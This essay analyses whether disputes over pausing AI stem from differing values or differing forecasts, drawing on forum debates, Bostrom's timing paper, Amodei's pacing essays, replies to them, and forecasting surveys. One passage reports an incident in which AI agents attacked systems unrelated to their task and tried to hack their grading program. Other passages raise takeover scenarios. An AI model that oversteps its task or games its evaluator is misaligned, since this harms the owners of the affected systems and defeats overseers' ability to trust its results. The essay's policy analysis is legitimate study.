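On Greenblatt's forecasts, a two-year delay would lower the risk by six to nine percentage points. That is worthwhile unless each year of delay does more harm than the deaths of 3 to 4.5% of people, about four to six times the ordinary death rate. Barnett thinks delay does harm beyond the deaths, because AI would also make life richer and more interesting for the 8 billion people now alive. Someone who gave that enough weight could accept all of Greenblatt's forecasts and still want to proceed.

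Barnett's own comments suggest that this isn't the main difference. Barnett argued that saving billions of lives could justify a tiny increase in existential risk, but added that this would look much less reasonable if delay were expected to reduce the risk greatly. When Greenblatt said that even a five-year pause might halve the risk, Barnett answered that their core disagreement was probably factual. Barnett doubted that any delay, even a long and well-timed one, would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount, but acknowledged having said little to justify this, and the thread didn't settle the question.

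### A belief that looked like a value

A few comments cleared up another misunderstanding. Greenblatt said that, all things considered, he would trade about 0.1% of existential risk for a year of delay. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this very aggressive. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01%.

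Greenblatt then explained that his 0.1% figure included a prediction. He assumed the United States had already begun to delay AI for safety. He thought each further year of delay brought perhaps a 1% chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which someone might develop powerful AI under worse government. Without such shocks, and counting only ordinary deaths as the harm from waiting, his figure was 0.002%. Habryka said he had read the 0.1% as simply trading extinction risk against a year of benefits, and agreed that it made sense once it included the shocks.

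Without the shocks, Greenblatt would accept only a fifth of the risk that Habryka thought society would accept, though Habryka had thought Greenblatt unusually willing to risk extinction. A belief about what might go wrong during a delay explains the difference between 0.1% and 0.002%. The difference between 0.002% and the 0.7% of the 2024 exchange comes mostly from how much the long-run future counts.

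Another way to compare these figures is to ask how long a delay would be worthwhile if it removed one percentage point of risk.

| Risk reduction needed for a year of delay | Whose figure | Delay that one point would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Riggs, counting living people | 1 year |
| 0.7 points | Barnett and Kokotajlo in 2024, for people who mostly care about those now alive | 17 months |
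| 0.1 points | Greenblatt, including shocks | 10 years |
| 0.01 points | Habryka's guess at what society would accept | 100 years |
| 0.002 points | Greenblatt, counting only ordinary deaths as a cost | 500 years |

Suppose someone starts from Barnett's 4% but accepts that five years of delay would halve the risk. The gain is then 0.4 points a year, which is too little for the first two rows but enough for the other three. In this middle range, people who agree on every forecast can still reach different verdicts because their values differ. Halving Greenblatt's 30% takeover risk over five years would reduce it by three points a year, which is enough for every row.

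Barnett and Greenblatt also argued about which row matches common sense. Barnett thought most people were closer to 1% than to 0.1%, citing heavy spending on health care, large government debts, falling birth rates and low spending on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that people spend even less on preventing ageing. Barnett answered that anti-smoking campaigns and much of ordinary medicine do in effect slow ageing, and Greenblatt partly changed his mind.

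Spending is weak evidence for either side because, as Manski warns, it reflects what people expect as well as what they want. What most people value is also a factual question, so someone could be wrong about it and still think that most people have the wrong values.

### Where the agreement on values ends

Riggs and Barnett began by assuming their values were similar, and for the 1% rule they were. Michael Dickens pointed out that the rule holds only for people who don't care at all about those not yet born. Riggs agreed that valuing them would drastically lower the reduction in risk he required.

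Barnett objected that unborn people are only potential people, since our choices decide whether they exist, so their moral status is much less clear than that of people already alive. This is a disagreement in values, like Ana and Ben's once Ana counted future generations, and forecasts of safety research are irrelevant to it.

Barnett also said that anyone who counts future beings should count future AIs. On this view, morality depends on whether beings get what they want, and an AI that makes long-term plans has wants that count, however odd they seem to us. A takeover might then replace human descendants with AI ones instead of leaving the future empty. Whether AI preferences matter is a question of value. Greenblatt replied that even if they do, worlds run by AIs could differ in value by many orders of magnitude. This reply relies on predictions about what such AIs would do. For example,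 an AI might create huge numbers of other AIs whose wishes go unmet, or fill space with machinery too simple to wish for anything.

If AI successors would be exactly as valuable as human ones, concern for the future adds nothing to the case for waiting. But if the future matters a thousand times as much as everyone now alive, and would be 1% worse if AIs ran it, that loss would be ten times as great as the loss of the present generation. Someone who gives the future that much weight would need to be very sure what the AIs would be like before treating a takeover as harmless.

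In arguing about enforcement, Barnett and Greenblatt disagreed about whether a slowdown would reduce freedom at all. This is a difference in beliefs, though it can look like a difference in how much each values freedom and safety. Barnett feared that an international body able to enforce a pause would leave the world less free and less dynamic, and he called some proposals authoritarian or even totalitarian. Greenblatt also worried about concentrated power but expected a well-timed slowdown to reduce it. If AI improves very fast, a small group could gain enormous power before anyone else has time to react, and AI could help it carry out a coup.

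The same thing happened more sharply under Tabarrok's post. A commenter, Rudi C, wrote that extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Wei Dai replied that his parents definitely had and he arguably had, and that he supported a pause partly because he expected AGI to make totalitarianism more likely. Richard Ngo thought that the regulation favoured by people with a p(doom) above 80% had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. These are beliefs too, and they could mean that a pause adds more risk than it removes.

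Two more values that the 1% rule leaves out came up in 2025. Yair Halberstadt asked Riggs whether the rule meant he would press a button with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of making everyone immortal, if there were no other way to immortality. Riggs's gut reaction was no. Greenblatt guessed that ordinary people who care only about the living would put off AI indefinitely if they expected it to kill between 5% and 20% of people, even if waiting made it no safer. Bostrom's calculations for a choice between launching now and never put the limits on acceptable risk at 97% and 93%. If Greenblatt is even roughly right, those calculations leave out most of ordinary people's caution.

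David Patterson raised the issue of consent. He imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her life to 200 years. The injection would raise the girl's life expectancy, but her mother would still be very upset. In the 2024 thread, Amalthea had objected that whoever builds AGI takes a deadly risk on everyone else's behalf. Barnett replied that a group that forcibly stops AGI also decides for everyone, since people will then die of old age without having agreed to it. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether imposing a risk is worse than withholding a cure.

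### How far concern for living people goes

In a separate discussion of the campaign group PauseAI, an opponent of a pause distinguished two arguments for one. Some people think a pause would reduce existential risk only slightly, but that even a slight reduction outweighs everything else. Others think it would reduce the risk a good deal. The writer wanted to debate the first argument on ethical grounds and the second on empirical ones. In the writer's view, a five-year delay wouldn't be worth it if it removed 0.001 percentage points of risk, but might be worth campaigning for if it removed ten. Someone replied that a five-year delay would in fact remove about ten points.

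The same writer asked how many people literally accept Bostrom's 2003 comparison and would pause for ten million years to remove a single point, and took the disagree votes on earlier comments as a sign that some might. Greenblatt's figures in the 2025 thread suggest that someone can care mostly about the long-run future without going that far. He describes himself that way, yet his lowest figure would justify a delay of about 500 years for one point, 20,000 times shorter than Bostrom's. At that rate, a five-year pause would have to remove 0.01 points, so even he should turn down the one that removes 0.001.

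The writer's own reason for rejecting the ten-million-year pause was that the far future is hard to predict, so we should give distant benefits less weight. That is a belief about forecasting. It leads to the same kind of discount as impatience, but someone could hold it while caring about people in a million years as much as people today.

Habryka made the opposite complaint in the discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. He said that people who care only about the living will slow AI down only if each year of delay removes more than 1% of extinction risk, and that anyone who followed this policy consistently would more likely than not cause extinction within a century. A 1% risk every year compounds to 63% over 100 years. Greenblatt answered that he didn't expect a long series of such gambles, since few choices other than AI offer much longer lives in exchange for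 human control of the future.

He also said that his beliefs about AI justify the demanding measures he most wants now, even if only living people count. These include much more spending on safety and probably a delay of about ten years before anyone builds wildly superhuman AI. During those years, people could use AIs at or below the level of top human experts, which might prevent some of the deaths that would otherwise occur during the delay. He gave about a 7% chance that the world will come close to doing as much as this narrower morality would justify. But he accepted that this morality would not support the much longer pauses that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often discusses.

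## The disputes of 2026 over Bostrom's paper and over pacing AI

Greenblatt cares mostly about the long-run future, but in 2025 he worked out how cautious someone who cared only about people alive today should be. Bostrom did the same at much greater length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which upset some people who had learned to worry about AI from his earlier work. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development started another argument, largely among people who wanted to slow down. Bostrom's critics mostly attacked his values, while Amodei's mostly disputed facts, though some also attributed his position to his interests.

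### Objections to Bostrom's values

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent. He was struck that it covers only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier papers about the vast number of people who might live in the far future helped found longtermism, the view that protecting that future should be a priority. Bostrom says in the paper that he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström called this "a kind of deniability clause" and argued that it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation, even though he is responsible for which calculation he publishes first.

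Online, one commenter compared Bostrom's approach to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone in the way of a goal. Another replied that people who give much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views, because it isn't obvious that creating new happy people is altruistic while existing people suffer. The second commenter seems right that such views aren't selfish, since someone can hold one and care equally about all 8 billion people now alive. But the two still disagree about who counts morally, and no discovery about AI safety would narrow that disagreement.

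Some readers were surprised that Bostrom would argue this way. One suggested that a faction of his "moral parliament" had staged a coup. The moral parliament is a metaphor for how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right can give several theories influence over their decisions. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better view and deserved separate study. His earlier papers had worked out the impersonal view in the same way, he said, and that view is even further from how governments make decisions.

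The harshest critic wasn't satisfied and offered to bet that Bostrom does want the person-affecting view to weigh heavily in public policy. The critic had some reason to think so, because the paper states without qualification that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. Still, winning the bet would only show what Bostrom thinks, not that building superintelligence is a bad idea.

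Other critics accepted that only living people count, but complained that Bostrom had left out much of what living people care about. People want their children to have good lives, they don't want the world to end, and many want to go on living in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said that while concern for one's children favours waiting, concern for one's parents weighs against it. Häggström expects that most people would dismiss the question as crazy if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000.

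The commenters used evidence to argue about how much people care about humanity's future, which is a factual question about values. The harshest critic pointed out that climate policy looks decades ahead and that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. The critic blamed short-sighted policy on the difficulty of predicting the future, but said the effect of extinction is easy to predict. On that account, neglect of the future could come from a lack of foresight or a lack of concern, which is Manski's problem again. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on comforts for the present population and leave their successors large debts. The critic conceded that governments don't care equally about future people, but thought this was drastically different from being indifferent to extinction.

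Häggström also objected that Bostrom never mentions consent. He conceded that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He took the omission as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". Bostrom's stated position doesn't justify that charge. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, so he hasn't claimed that anyone may launch without asking. But consent is a real moral objection that would stand even if all of Bostrom's forecasts were right, though people's consent would presumably depend on how much safer they expected a later launch to be.

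Another reader objected to the finding that, if the only choice is to launch now or never, a launch raises average life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. In that calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the certain killing, because the survivors could rebuild, and that since the killing is plainly horrible, the gamble must be too. Bostrom replied that the figure shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that holding a lottery and killing the losers may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers match.

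### How much the value choice contributes

The 97% limit applies only when waiting isn't an option. If launch can be delayed, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the danger. Häggström mentions cases in which Bostrom's calculations favour launching at once despite a 95% risk of doom. In the basic timing model, without discounting, that happens only if safety research removes less than about 0.06% of the remaining risk a year. Even for someone who discounts at 5% and expects life after launch to be infinitely better, it has to remove less than 0.4% a year. So favouring an immediate launch at 95% risk requires a very bleak belief about safety research as well as a narrow view of who counts.

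The table separates the effects of values and beliefs, using Bostrom's formulas and a starting risk of 50%. In the last column, the risk that something other than AI destroys humanity is 0.1% a year. Neither column includes discounting.

| Rate of safety progress | Counting only people alive today | Counting future people in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Wait 170 years |
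| 5% a year | Wait 8.8 years | Wait 64 years |
| 10% a year | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 38 years |

If safety research makes progress at 1% a year, whether to pause depends entirely on the choice of values. At 0.05%, that choice makes no difference, because the research is too slow to be worth waiting for on either view. At 5% or 10%, the two views support very different delays but agree on whether to pause for the next few years. Values matter more when the starting risk is lower. At 20% risk and 5% progress, for example, Bostrom's view favours launching now, while the impersonal view favours waiting 46 years.

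Critics of the paper could therefore have argued for a pause of several years without rejecting its values, on the grounds that the risk is high and safety research can reduce it at a decent rate, but they hardly made this argument. Häggström lists progress in alignment among the paper's parameters but doesn't say how fast he expects it to be. A commenter who reran the model reported that, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, and presented this as another reason to be horrified by the framework. With progress of 50% a year, the best time to launch under the same framework is when the risk is 3.4%.

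The commenters did raise other factual questions. One asked why Bostrom had given so little space to ordinary medical research, which might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, as would progress in cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Another commenter feared that powerful people would get an AI to obey them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. That possibility makes a bad launch worse than Bostrom assumes, but it doesn't clearly strengthen the case for delay, because safety research that makes AI more obedient would do little to prevent such servitude and might make it easier to impose.

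One reader worried that launching would never be the best choice under the model, because if a three-year wait is best today, another three-year wait might be best next year for the people alive then. If the risk falls as expected, it will be closer to the launch threshold next year, and the remaining wait will be two years. But a government could postpone the launch indefinitely if it kept expecting progress that didn't come.

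Bostrom notes in the paper that people may state different preferences about timing because they hold different empirical beliefs. Few of his critics applied this point to him. They treated his apparent preference for an early launch as a moral failing, although many of the paper's results favouring an early launch also depend on safety progress being slow.

### Amodei's change of verdict

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concludes that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, though anyone judging by temperament would count him among the impatient. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

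Amodei gives two reasons for alarm. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but he fears that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

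Neither reason shows that a delay would help, which Amodei treats as a separate question. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if slowing down gained even a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and researchers used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

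He explains his move from rejecting a pause in 2023 to supporting a slowdown in 2026 almost entirely by factual claims, mainly about how productive safety work is. He doesn't claim to care more about extinction than before, or less about the sick. Belrose, who opposed a pause in 2023 because researchers needed stronger models to study, could have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

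Amodei doesn't put a number on "greatly". If it means halving his published 10–25% chance of disaster over two years, each year would remove about 2.5 to 6 percentage points. That is several times the break-even reduction for people alive today, so one can reach his conclusion without concern for future generations.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. (If the probability were fixed, a delay would remove no risk.) He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become "very small". But he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states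 must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Lifland replied the next day for the AI Futures Project. He agreed with much of the essay but thought it far too optimistic about how long alignment research would take. His group doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work.

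| Question | Amodei | AI Futures Project | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How low should the risk be? | "Very small" | Low enough for high confidence that the AI is safe | Values, mostly |
| How long will that take? | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Many years | What delay achieves |
| Should the United States pause now? | No, only slow down | Yes, and then negotiate with China | How China would respond |
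| What if China refuses a deal? | Stay ahead and hold it back with export controls | Resume as slowly as possible without losing to China | Whether losing to China is acceptable |

The second row is a belief gap, but it matters less for the next year or two than it seems to. Suppose Clara and Omar both start from a 25% risk and want to bring it down to 1%. Clara thinks this will take two years, so that each year removes 80% of the remaining risk. Omar thinks it will take ten, at about 28% a year. These are the percentage points they would expect each year of delay to remove:

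| Year of delay | Clara | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | Almost nothing | 1.0 |
| 10 | Almost nothing | 0.4 |

Both should want the first two years of delay, whoever's interests they count. In the third year, the gain Clara expects is close to break-even for people alive today, while the gain Omar expects is still several times larger. Someone who knew only that Omar wanted a much longer delay might think he cared more about extinction, and someone who knew only that Clara expected a larger gain from the first year might think she supported pausing more strongly.

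Their shared target of 1% depends partly on values. By Omar's forecast, someone who counts only living people and judges by the average outcome should launch after about seven years, at a risk of about 2.6%, because waiting an eighth year would lose slightly more lives than the reduction in risk would save on average. Waiting until the risk falls to 1% requires some concern for future people or a special dread of extinction. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives a number for "very small". If one of them means 3% and the other 0.1%, their difference in values will become visible only after the easy reductions in risk have been made.

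Amodei's promise to stop is the best evidence that the dispute is about facts, because it shows that a different belief would change his position. But he promised to stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible, while Lifland claims that it will take a long time. Amodei doesn't say in the essay what he would do if he became convinced that it would take ten years. He might stop then too, or he might continue because of his concerns about authoritarian states and lost benefits.

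Lifland may also overstate the gap. He reads Amodei as thinking that slowing down within the United States would probably be enough, and admits that Amodei doesn't say this explicitly. In September, Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan, and in November he repeated that the United States should pursue it with China. Amodei may regard a deal as useful rather than necessary, or he may have written less about the part he thinks is hardest.

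### What beliefs about China add

The last row of the table of positions shows more agreement than is apparent from the public argument. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. But if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, it would support resuming development. Like Amodei, its members aren't willing to let China win. They and Amodei disagree about whether stopping first would make a deal more likely or just give China time to catch up.

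The size of the American lead matters to both plans. Lifland and his colleagues put it at about a year, which is too short to allow many years of delay, so Lifland thinks a deal is probably necessary. A one-year lead would barely allow even the year or two of delay in Amodei's plan. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills to that end, one of them on chip security. Someone who doubts that export controls work should expect a slowdown without a deal to provide less time for safety research, whatever they think of the research.

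A dispute about companies pausing alone involves the same kind of disagreement. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) complains that Scott Alexander had argued against a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products, then restarts the research if nobody else follows. This would harm the company much less than an unconditional halt, and might still persuade others. Irving acknowledges that the condition is hard to apply, because a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

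Beliefs about China also affect how harmful a delay seems. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading political systems can shape the rules for using it. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI is powerful enough to outweigh all of those, why assume that the United States would still control it? Anyone persuaded by these objections can accept a longer delay without changing their view of safety research.

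Amodei and Lifland may also differ in values. Someone who thinks a worldwide authoritarian state would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept more risk from AI to prevent it than someone who thinks such a state would be terrible but survivable. Amodei and Lifland don't compare the two outcomes this way, so readers can't tell from their essays whether they differ on this.

The benefits of AI divide them less than one might expect. Losing a year of those benefits is a small loss compared with cutting the risk that everyone dies by several percentage points. The loss becomes a serious consideration only late in a long delay, when each further year reduces the risk by little.

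One response to the September essay did state a plain difference in values. In a passage that Manton Reece (2026) quoted with some unease, the newsletter Stratechery called national or global regulation of intelligence so off-putting that its author would "rather roll the dice". The passage continues, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." The author also bets on "humans figuring it out", but the main point would hold even with a gloomier forecast. Suppose someone thinks life under a permanent global regulator would be worth 5% less to everybody. At a 20% risk of extinction, the regulator would have to lower the risk by more than four percentage points to be worth having. Better evidence about safety research might show that it could. That evidence wouldn't persuade someone who puts the loss at 30%, because even removing the whole risk wouldn't make up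 for it.

### Explanations from motive

Häggström, writing before the pacing essays, described Amodei as pressing ahead at full speed, driven more by "glory and ambition" than by money. Amodei has since argued for slowing the whole industry and announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. The delay is short, and forecasters expect it to postpone dangerous AI by only days, so it is weak evidence that he has changed. Still, Häggström's description would not have led readers to expect Amodei to argue for a slowdown or announce a delay.

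In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and observes that Amodei isn't worried enough to postpone the share sale. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but it could explain almost any position Amodei took. A company in the lead might want a slower race to protect its lead, or a faster one to please investors, and neither motive shows whether an extra year or two would make AI safer.

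Karpf has a better argument about institutions. Amodei compares the independent evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a factual claim, and if it's true, a voluntary slowdown will remove less risk than Amodei hopes. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models before release and during training. Lifland supports that power, though he expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

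Amodei believes that good management and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. Mowshowitz writes that he "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the front of the field and pushing rivals to adopt its safety practices. Amodei does offer reasons, such as the effect of careful training and of safeguards against misuse. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei asserts the rest more than he argues for it. People do tend to believe what their careers require, but the belief may still be correct. Mowshowitz's factual objection, that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, would apply equally to someone with nothing to gain.

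### Whether a pause would end

In November 2026, two writers on LessWrong disagreed about whether a stopped AI industry would ever restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters "way, way, way more" than avoiding too much regulation. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, and thinks a stop is unlikely to last an extremely long time.

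Grace calls the difference in stakes an obvious fact, but it depends on the reader's values and on her forecast that AI development would restart. If the unnecessary delay lasts a year, her claim holds on almost any view, since even for people alive today, extinction is about 130 times as bad as a year of ordinary deaths. If the delay lasts fifty years, most people now alive will die during it, and someone who counts only them can't call that minuscule. Someone who gives future generations full weight still can, unless the delay becomes permanent. The less a reader cares about future people, the sooner development has to restart for Grace's claim to hold.

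She bases the forecast on the idea that people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares opponents to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. To her, they seem to think present society is much more capable of acting than any future one, though she admits she may be missing something.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives a different reason. Progress in AI depends on cheaper computing, which continues in the long run, and on rising investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period when funding dries up. As a sign of how easily investors take fright, the essay mentions the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. None of this requires future people to be passive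 or forgetful, so Grace's guess about how her opponents think doesn't fit this one.

The argument gives more reason to expect a slow restart than no restart. By wolajacy's own account, computing would keep getting cheaper during the winter, so a later generation could build superintelligence with less investment. Investors' reaction would also depend on the kind of pause. A company that moved its researchers to products, as Irving suggests, would still have something to sell.

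The essay also makes the value claim that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Its reason is the slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies". That is true of everyone now alive, but humanity would continue because new people would be born. A reader who thinks the survival of humanity is most of what matters therefore has little reason to accept the claim.

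One example can combine the forecast and the value judgment. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and a permanent stop would be as bad as extinction. Going ahead then gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. Pausing gives a 90% chance if development restarts and none if it doesn't, so pausing is better if the chance of a permanent stop is below 11%. Grace would presumably put the chance below 11%, and wolajacy would put it higher. Evidence about how other industries recovered from long interruptions could help to decide between them.

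If human civilisation without superintelligence would be half as good as a successful launch, the pause is worthwhile up to a 25% chance of a permanent stop. If civilisation without superintelligence would be more than 80% as good, the pause is worthwhile even if AI development is certain never to resume, so someone who believes this doesn't need to settle the argument about investors.

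## Surveys and experiments on what divides disputants

People who argue about AI in public aren't a random sample, and anyone choosing which of their disputes to examine can easily pick the ones that fit a favored conclusion. Systematic studies avoid some of this bias. The two large studies of AI-risk arguments mostly found differences in belief, while a well-known survey of economists mostly found differences in values. The findings differ partly because the studies asked about different things.

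### What AI disputants disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. They had the models break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, then sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, looking for claims that couldn't both be true. They also separated basic disagreements from those that would disappear once the pair settled a more basic one.

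About 7,500 pairs of conclusions contradicted each other. On average, 40% of a pair's basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values, even though values made up 17% of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

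The method can detect differences in values, which made up about a third of the disagreements in the debate about AI companions. But speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42% of the value premises. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, though these came from the same 30 summaries the students had used to check an earlier version. Their check covered only the extraction of arguments, not the sorting of disagreements.

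A bigger limitation for the argument about pausing is that these conclusions are about how dangerous AI is, not what to do about it. A forecast of danger is a belief, so people who disagree about it will naturally disagree mostly about other beliefs. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that extinction is unacceptable and still differ a hundredfold in how much delay they would accept to avoid a given risk of it. Koçak and colleagues worked from interviews and did not ask anyone how much risk a year of delay removes.

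Values are more visible in one of their examples about jobs, where the argument was partly about policy. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four basic disagreements are about causes, such as whether the gains will be widely shared. The other two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help the people it harms. Values account for only 7% of basic disagreements in the jobs debate as a whole, so this pair isn't typical.

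### A panel that forecast a pause

In a study run in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about a pause. The study, reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

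The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also estimated the chance of catastrophe if particular events, including a six-month pause, happened by 2030.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
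|---|---|---|
| Chance of a six-month pause | 5% | 3% |
| Catastrophe if the pause happens | 9% | 0.09% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 21.75% | 0.10% |

The concerned group's forecast of risk was almost 13 percentage points lower given a six-month pause, a larger drop than Kokotajlo guessed for a whole well-timed year. Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading these forecasts as causal estimates, because most participants seem to have considered everything they would infer from the event, not just its effects. As with Plan A, governments able to agree on a pause would probably also handle AI better in other ways.

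Participants also didn't estimate the last row directly. The researchers calculated it from each person's other answers:

risk without a pause = (overall risk − chance of a pause × risk with a pause) / (1 − chance of a pause)

When someone thinks a pause is very unlikely, this figure is close to their overall forecast, whatever effect they think a pause would have. A better question would describe two worlds that are identical until a coin toss decides whether the pause begins, and ask for a forecast in each. The difference between the two forecasts would be the person's estimate of the pause's effect.

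Participants in the study also estimated the chance that by 2030 researchers would have a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. Both groups put it at 5%. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 2% with such a solution and about 24% without one, while the sceptics' was 0.10% either way. So the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant agreed on how likely a solution was, but disagreed on how much risk it would remove.

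These forecasts differ enough that people with the same values could reach opposite verdicts on a pause. For someone who counts only people alive today, removing the sceptics' entire 0.12% risk would prevent fewer expected deaths than ordinarily occur in two months. But the study's definition of catastrophe excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, and the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100. Removing all of that risk would prevent about as many expected deaths as ordinarily occur in 9 to 16 months, still too few to justify a long pause.

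But a low forecast doesn't determine which policies someone will support. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Someone with that view might support a pause that another sceptic would reject.

The groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of AI doing severe harm over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Someone who expects the danger centuries from now can agree that AI is dangerous and still think a pause in the 2020s would achieve almost nothing.

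The small change in views after two months of discussion does not show that the disputants had hidden values, because scientists also often keep their views after working with opponents on empirical questions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done such work. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

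### Where the sceptics saw caution

At the end of the project, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists and judged that the groups understood each other well. But they didn't ask participants whether the other side had represented them fairly, and some participants complained of being misunderstood.

When listing the best arguments for concern, the sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to include precaution, the principle that people should guard against extremely bad outcomes even if they are unlikely. The concerned participants mostly gave beliefs: alignment is hard, AI is improving quickly, and companies have reasons to be careless. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' lists also omitted the concerned side's claim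 that survival requires many things to go right.

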